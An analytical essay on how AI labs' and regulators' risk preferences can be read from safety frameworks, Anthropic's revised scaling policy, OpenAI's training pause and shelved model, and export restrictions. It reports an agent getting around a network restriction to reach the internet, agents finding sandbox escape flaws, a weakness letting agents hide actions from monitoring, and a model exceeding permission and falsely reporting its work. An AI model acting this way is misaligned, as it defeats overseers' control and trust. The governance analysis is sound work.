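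The number of respondents needed depends on how small an effect the survey has to detect. Suppose the coefficient on j is only −0.05, a quarter of the company's, and λ is again 20. If respondents choose between the mixed toss and the all-or-nothing toss, about 62% should pick the mixed one. Detecting a majority of that size with the usual 80% reliability takes about 130 answers. If each person answers five such cards, the survey needs at least 26 people, and probably somewhat more because one person's answers tend to resemble each other. A board of seven directors would provide only 35 answers, so it is better to use the cards to start an interview, in which each director can explain a choice and the interviewer can adjust the odds until the director is indifferent.

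## Observed choices of AI labs and regulators

A board of seven directors may be too small to survey, but its lab's choices also provide evidence of its risk preferences. For example, the lab publishes a safety policy and sometimes delays a model even though the delay hurts the lab. Unlike survey answers, these choices have consequences, but they are harder to interpret because outsiders rarely know what the decision-makers believed or which options they rejected.

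### How a framework turns a risk level into safeguards

A frontier safety framework is a lab's policy for managing catastrophic risks from its most capable models. *A Frontier AI Risk Management Framework* (Campos, Papadatos et al., 2025) describes how one should work. The lab first states how much risk it will accept (its "risk tolerance"), ideally as a probability and severity of harm per year. It then studies how a model's abilities could lead to that harm and sets two thresholds. When a model reaches the capability threshold, for example by completing certain hacking tasks, the lab has to meet the safeguard threshold, for example by blocking a given share of dangerous requests.

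Suppose a lab accepts at most a 1% chance per year that its model enables an attack on a power grid. Its analysts estimate that a model able to complete the hacking tasks would create a 20% chance if anyone could use it freely. They assume that this chance falls in proportion to the share of dangerous requests the lab blocks. The safeguards then have to block at least 95% of those requests, since 5% of 20% is 1%. If the next model would create a 50% chance, the safeguards have to block at least 98%.

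Campos and colleagues point out that the acceptable level of risk, the capability and the safeguards are linked, so fixing any two determines the third. To infer the acceptable level from the capability and the safeguards, an outsider also needs the lab's own risk estimates. If the lab thinks free access would create a 20% chance of harm, blocking 95% of requests leaves a 1% chance. If it thinks free access would create a 2% chance, the same safeguards leave a 0.1% chance, which implies an acceptable level ten times stricter.

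### What the published frameworks leave out

In *Evaluating AI Providers' Frontier Safety Frameworks*, SaferAI researchers turned their organisation's proposal into 65 weighted criteria and scored twelve companies' frameworks against them. A framework gets 0% on a criterion it doesn't mention and 100% for an exemplary treatment, and a commitment worded "we may" scores lower than one worded "we will". Two researchers did the first scoring and two others checked it. Overall scores ran from 8% for Cohere to 34% for Anthropic, with a median of 18%. A company that matched the best of the twelve on every criterion would score 54%.

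The companies did especially badly on defining and setting an acceptable-risk level. Only three scored above 10%.

| Company | Harm the framework describes | Score |
|---|---|---|
| Meta | A list of catastrophic outcomes, such as widespread economic damage from large-scale fraud | 22% |
| OpenAI | Death or grave injury of thousands of people, or hundreds of billions of dollars in damage | 16% |
| xAI | More than 100 deaths or $1 billion in damage from weapons of mass destruction or cyberterrorism | 13% |
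| Google DeepMind | "Heightened risk of severe harm", without a definition | Below 10% |

None of the twelve companies says what probability of such harm it would accept. Without that probability, xAI naming a much smaller disaster than OpenAI doesn't show that it is more cautious. A lab that tolerates a 5% chance of 100 deaths, for example, is less cautious than one that tolerates a 0.01% chance of thousands. Almost none of the companies describes seeking outside advice on what level of risk to accept, or justifies departing from what other industries accept.

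A high score would not show that a lab is cautious either. SaferAI checked whether a framework contains a commitment, not how good it is, so a lab that openly accepted a 30% yearly chance of catastrophe could outscore one that accepted almost none but kept its figure private. The criteria also come from SaferAI's own proposal. Finally, labs may behave better or worse than their documents suggest. For instance, xAI released Grok 4 without the evaluation results it had promised to share.

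Labs may keep their limits vague for legal reasons. California's SB-53 requires large developers to publish a framework and allows fines of up to $1 million each time a developer violates its own framework. A lab that writes down a precise limit gives regulators something to enforce, so even a very cautious lab has a reason to stay vague.

A lab can also remove a limit when a model gets close to it. xAI's draft framework included specific capability thresholds, but xAI dropped them from the final version in August 2025. Grok 4, released the month before, had exceeded the draft thresholds on tests of hacking ability. xAI may have decided that the thresholds were badly chosen, or that it didn't want to pay for the safeguards. It gave no clear explanation, so the change is weak evidence of its attitude to risk.

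### Who should set the level

Campos and colleagues think regulators should set the acceptable level of risk through a democratic process, as the US Federal Aviation Administration does for catastrophic aircraft failures. Until then, they want labs to state their levels openly, consult the public and justify any departure from the norms of other industries. The main argument for this is that most of the people a catastrophe would harm have no say in a lab's decisions.

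The main difficulty is measurement. Raman, Madkour and colleagues (2025), in *Intolerable Risk Threshold Recommendations for Artificial Intelligence*, note that probability estimates for rare or new kinds of catastrophe rest on debatable assumptions and may give a very broad range instead of a clear threshold. They recommend wide safety margins and deliberation among many parties. At the Seoul summit in May 2024, 16 companies promised to define thresholds for intolerable risk, and 27 countries and the EU announced that they intended to do the same.

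The EU has so far left much of the decision to the labs. A developer can show that it complies with the AI Act by signing the Code of Practice and giving its framework to the AI Office. Raman and colleagues quote the Code's second draft, which asked signatories to state when they would stop developing or deploying a model because their safeguards were insufficient. The final Code, which the European Commission published in July 2025, has signatories define and justify their own risk tiers and allow a safety margin. They may go ahead with a model only if they judge its systemic risks acceptable. The risk level a lab chooses under these rules partly reflects what it expects the AI Office to accept.

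### Anthropic's condition about competitors

Anthropic used to promise more than most labs. Williams and Freund report in *Anthropic's RSP v3.0* that its earlier policy committed it to pause development and deployment if it couldn't put the required safeguards in place before a model reached the next capability level. In February 2026, Anthropic replaced this with a policy that depends partly on what competitors do. PC Gamer's *Anthropic ditches its defining safety promise to pause dangerous AI development* quotes Anthropic's chief science officer, Jared Kaplan, as doubting that unilateral commitments made sense "if competitors are blazing ahead".

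The July 2026 version of Anthropic's *Responsible Scaling Policy* (2026) separates what the company will do on its own from what it recommends for the whole industry. It commits to delaying "highly capable" models, meaning roughly those that could replace its entire research staff or double the pace of AI progress, in two situations:

- Anthropic has clear evidence that no competitor will soon have such a model. It will then delay as long as necessary to make a strong case that catastrophic risk is contained, unless it stops believing that it has a significant lead.
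- Anthropic has strong evidence that every competitor with such a model, or about to have one, can make that case. It will then delay until its own safeguards are at least as good as theirs.

If a single competitor adopts a better safeguard at a reasonable cost, Anthropic promises to make a significant effort to match it, but not necessarily to delay. The company also says it would strongly consider pausing in other circumstances.

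Its reason is that the danger to society depends on what all developers do. If only careful labs pause, the careless ones set the pace, and the careful ones lose their ability to do safety research. This argument is about the effects of pausing, so a lab could accept it without becoming less averse to risk.

A risk-neutral lab might consider a catastrophe as bad as 200 months of delay. If it can launch now with a 5% chance of causing one, or wait six months and cut the chance to 1%, it should wait, because the reduction is worth eight months of delay. If a competitor then launches a model with its own, independent 5% chance of causing a catastrophe, waiting would cut the overall chance from 9.75% to 5.95%. That reduction is worth 7.6 months, so the lab should still wait.

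But suppose the danger comes from criminals who would switch to the competitor's model. Waiting might then cut the overall chance only from 5% to 4%. To the lab, that reduction is worth only two months of delay, so it launches, even though its values and risk attitude haven't changed.

Anthropic's argument seems stronger for misuse than for accidents inside a lab, because a competitor's recklessness doesn't stop Anthropic's own models from sabotaging its research. The point about losing the ability to do safety research applies to both, but how strong it is depends on how much that research would reduce the danger.

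Anthropic's promise to delay when it is clearly ahead could eventually provide better evidence of its risk preferences than the rest of the policy, because fear of losing ground would explain less of its behaviour. If it had a year's lead and spent nine months of it on safety, we would learn something about how it trades delay against harm, provided it also published its estimates of the danger.

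### OpenAI's pause and its shelved release

After an incident on 20 September 2026, OpenAI made the expensive choice to suspend training, evaluation and tool-using work with its most capable models. One of its agents had got around a network restriction during training and reached a public chatbot, although it should have had no internet access. Mint's *OpenAI pauses GPT-6.1 Astra release over safety concerns* reports that monitoring software raised an alert after 15 minutes and that OpenAI stopped the training run about two and a half hours later.

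During the pause, OpenAI set teams of agents to break out of its restricted environments. The agents found previously unknown software flaws that let them move between systems and reach the internet. OpenAI fixed the flaws and resumed training on 1 October, 11 days after the pause began, according to The Tribune's *OpenAI resumes frontier AI model training after 11-day pause over security concerns*. The checks may not have caught everything. The Straits Times' *OpenAI resumes frontier AI training after security overhaul* (2026) reports that METR and Redwood Research, two organisations that evaluate AI safety, had found other weaknesses in a review earlier in the year, including one that could have let agents hide hundreds of actions from monitoring. OpenAI told them it had patched the flaws affecting its production safeguards, but they had not verified this.

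A risk-neutral lab might also have given up eleven days of training. Suppose OpenAI thought there was a 5% chance that its systems contained a flaw leading to harm as bad as ten months of delay. Finding and fixing the flaw would be worth about 15 days of delay on average, more than the eleven lost. The flaws that the agents found make the pause look wise in hindsight, but an analyst would need OpenAI's estimate of the risk on 20 September, before it knew about them.

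The pause also lasted as long as the repairs took, so its length does not show the longest delay OpenAI would have accepted. Oil companies' drilling decisions have the same limitation.

OpenAI also shelved GPT-6.1 Astra, which it had planned to release in October. In tests, the model sometimes carried on without asking for permission and gave false accounts of what it had done. Saachi Jain, OpenAI's head of safety systems, said the model "didn't quite meet the bar" on staying within scope and reporting its work. She also said that "there's a trade-off" in anything to do with safety and alignment, as Rai (2026) reports in *OpenAI shelves next-gen GPT-6.1 Astra model release over safety concerns*. Mint describes the trade-off as one between making the model more persistent at difficult tasks and keeping it within its authority.

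OpenAI appears to have chosen safety over capability when it shelved GPT-6.1 Astra, but a lab that cared only about sales might have done the same, because customers also dislike an assistant that exceeds its instructions and lies about it. OpenAI also gave up less than a whole model. It had already released GPT-6 Astra, and Asianet Newsable's *OpenAI Shelves Next-Gen 'GPT-6.1 Astra' Over Safety Failures* reports that OpenAI planned to train the new model further for use in later versions.

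OpenAI also faced outside pressure. Florida's attorney general had asked a court to stop it from deploying new models without external safety checks, and a Senate subcommittee was about to hold a hearing on rogue AI agents. Either could have made an October release unattractive, whatever OpenAI thought about the danger. But competition gave OpenAI a reason to release, since Anthropic launched a new model on the day the news broke.

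### Restrictions by governments

Governments have made fewer choices of this kind. On 12 June 2026, the US government used an export-control directive to suspend all foreign nationals' access to two Anthropic models, Mythos 5 and Fable 5. The Forecasting Research Institute did not count this as restricting a release, because both models had already been released. Its median expert gives a 50% chance that the US, the UK or the EU will restrict an initial release on safety grounds by 2030.

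The directive is poor evidence of how the government regards AI accidents. A model that might malfunction is about as dangerous in American hands as in foreign ones, so a restriction based on nationality suggests a concern about who can use the model. Officials may also have limited only foreign access because export controls let them do so and they lacked a quick legal way to impose a broader restriction.

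Inaction by a regulator is just as ambiguous about its risk preferences. Some of the institute's forecasters expect governments to hold off because labs restrain themselves, as Anthropic did when it initially withheld its Mythos model. If a lab withholds a dangerous model first, observers can't tell whether the regulator would have blocked its release.

### Why a pause does not identify a risk attitude

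Suppose a risk-neutral lab pauses for one month to prevent a possible disaster. The pause breaks even if the disaster has a 2% chance and is as bad as 50 months of delay, because 2% of 50 is one. It also breaks even if the disaster has a 20% chance and is as bad as five months of delay. Two labs might therefore both pause for a month even though one considers the disaster ten times as bad as the other does.

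Risk attitude is a third unknown. The table shows the smallest chance of disaster that would justify the pause, assuming the pause removes the danger completely. The loss from a delay grows with the square of the delay's length for the risk-averse lab and with the square root for the risk-seeking lab.

| The disaster is as bad as | Risk-averse | Risk-neutral | Risk-seeking |
|---|---|---|---|
| 5 months of delay | 4% | 20% | 45% |
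| 50 months of delay | 0.04% | 2% | 14% |

Someone who sees only the pause can't tell which of these six labs made it. Even knowing that the lab put the chance at 20% would rule out only the risk-seeking lab that considers the disaster as bad as five months.

Competition, legal duty and publicity make the problem worse. Measure everything in months of delay, and let p be the chance of disaster and H its severity. Let L be the legal trouble that the lab avoids by pausing, R the gain to its reputation and C the ground it loses to competitors. A risk-neutral lab pauses for a month if

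pH + L + R > 1 + C.

A lab's decision to pause or launch doesn't by itself show whether it is worried about the danger. If L and R add up to 1.5 and C is zero, the lab pauses even if it sees no danger. If p is 6%, H is 50, C is 2.5 and the other terms are zero, the lab launches even though it considers the danger worth three months of delay.

With enough decisions, an analyst could in principle separate these influences statistically if they varied independently. But a serious incident tends to change all of them together, because it makes a lab think its models are more dangerous and also attracts lawsuits and reporters. A law that takes effect on a date fixed long before would be more useful, because it changes L without providing new information about the danger. An analyst could use it to estimate how strongly labs respond to legal pressure, but p and H would still be unknown.

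### Limits as preferences and limits as commitments

Labs choose acceptable-risk levels in advance, unlike pauses, but these levels are hard to interpret as preferences. Suppose a lab's limit is a 1% chance of catastrophe per model. If this limit expressed the lab's preferences, the lab would accept any delay to cut the chance from 1.01% to 0.99%, but no delay to cut it from 0.99% to 0.01%, a reduction 49 times as large. Few people would endorse such preferences, and they conflict with expected utility theory, under which each percentage point of risk matters equally.

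The limit also gives odd results when it is applied separately to each of several models. Ten models that each carry an independent 0.9% chance of catastrophe would all pass, but the chance that at least one causes a catastrophe is 8.6%. A lab that considered any chance of catastrophe above 1% intolerable would object to the combined risk of the ten models.

The usual reply is that a limit is a commitment, not a description of preferences. A lab may expect to be tempted to exceed it when a launch is near and competitors are close, so it commits to the limit beforehand. Outsiders can also check whether a lab kept to a clear limit more easily than whether it weighed everything properly. SaferAI similarly argues that an explicit level makes any later weakening visible.

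This reply is convincing, but it means that a lab's limits are weaker evidence of its attitude to risk. Suppose a lab would accept a 2% chance of catastrophe in exchange for a model's benefits. It expects its staff to underestimate danger by half when a launch is near, so it sets the limit at 1%. An outsider who took the limit as the lab's preference would think the lab twice as cautious as it is, because the lower limit reflects the lab's distrust of its own future estimates.

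Anthropic's change to its Responsible Scaling Policy doesn't show that it became more willing to gamble, because a lab can also abandon a promise when it expects the promise to achieve less than before. In *Responsible Scaling Policy v3*, someone who pushed for the change describes it as a move away from "binding ourselves to the mast". They add that Anthropic had always been able to revise the policy and had warned that it might do so if competitors made no similar commitments. A commenter on the LessWrong version replies that the earlier text read as an unconditional promise, so making it conditional was a massive change. The commenter has a good point about how far outsiders can rely on such promises, but that is a separate question from Anthropic's willingness to gamble.

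### Records that would allow inference

Three kinds of record would make a lab's choices much more informative: the probabilities its staff stated before each decision, the options it rejected, and the budget it had. Suppose the records contain these two decisions:

- The lab accepted a four-week delay to remove a 10% chance of ten incidents.
- It refused a three-week delay to remove a 20% chance of five incidents.

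Both delays would have prevented one incident on average. If each week of delay is equally bad, the first decision implies that ten incidents are at least as bad as 40 weeks of delay, since 10% of 40 is four. The second implies that five incidents are at most as bad as 15 weeks. Five incidents are therefore less than half as bad as ten, so the lab is risk-averse about incidents over this range.

An analyst needs the probabilities to check whether the lab only thought the first danger more likely, and needs the refusal to set an upper limit on how bad the lab considers five incidents. The budget matters because the lab might have refused the second delay only because it had run out of cash, in which case the refusal would be little evidence of how it views incidents. The records should also describe any legal duties and competitors' plans at the time. To measure correlation aversion, an analyst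 would also need the chance that incidents and delay occur together under each option.

The estimates should be dated, and they should come from people who don't make the decision, as they did when the US Department of Energy compared its waste sites. Otherwise, a team that wants to launch can lower its estimate of the danger until the launch looks acceptable. The lab would then seem to have applied a cautious policy to optimistic forecasts.

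Anthropic's policy requires the company to publish a Risk Report every three to six months that describes the remaining danger and explains whether the benefits justify it. If Anthropic justifies going ahead partly by citing risks from other developers, the report must explain how that comparison affected the company's assessment. If the comparison played a major role, Anthropic's board and its Long-Term Benefit Trust, a separate oversight body, must approve the report. The policy doesn't require numerical probabilities or a list of rejected options.

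Adding both would take little extra work, since the company has to analyse the risks anyway. Anthropic could redact the sensitive parts and still show them to the external reviewers the policy provides for. A regulator could keep the same records for its own decisions, including those where it considered a restriction and decided against it.
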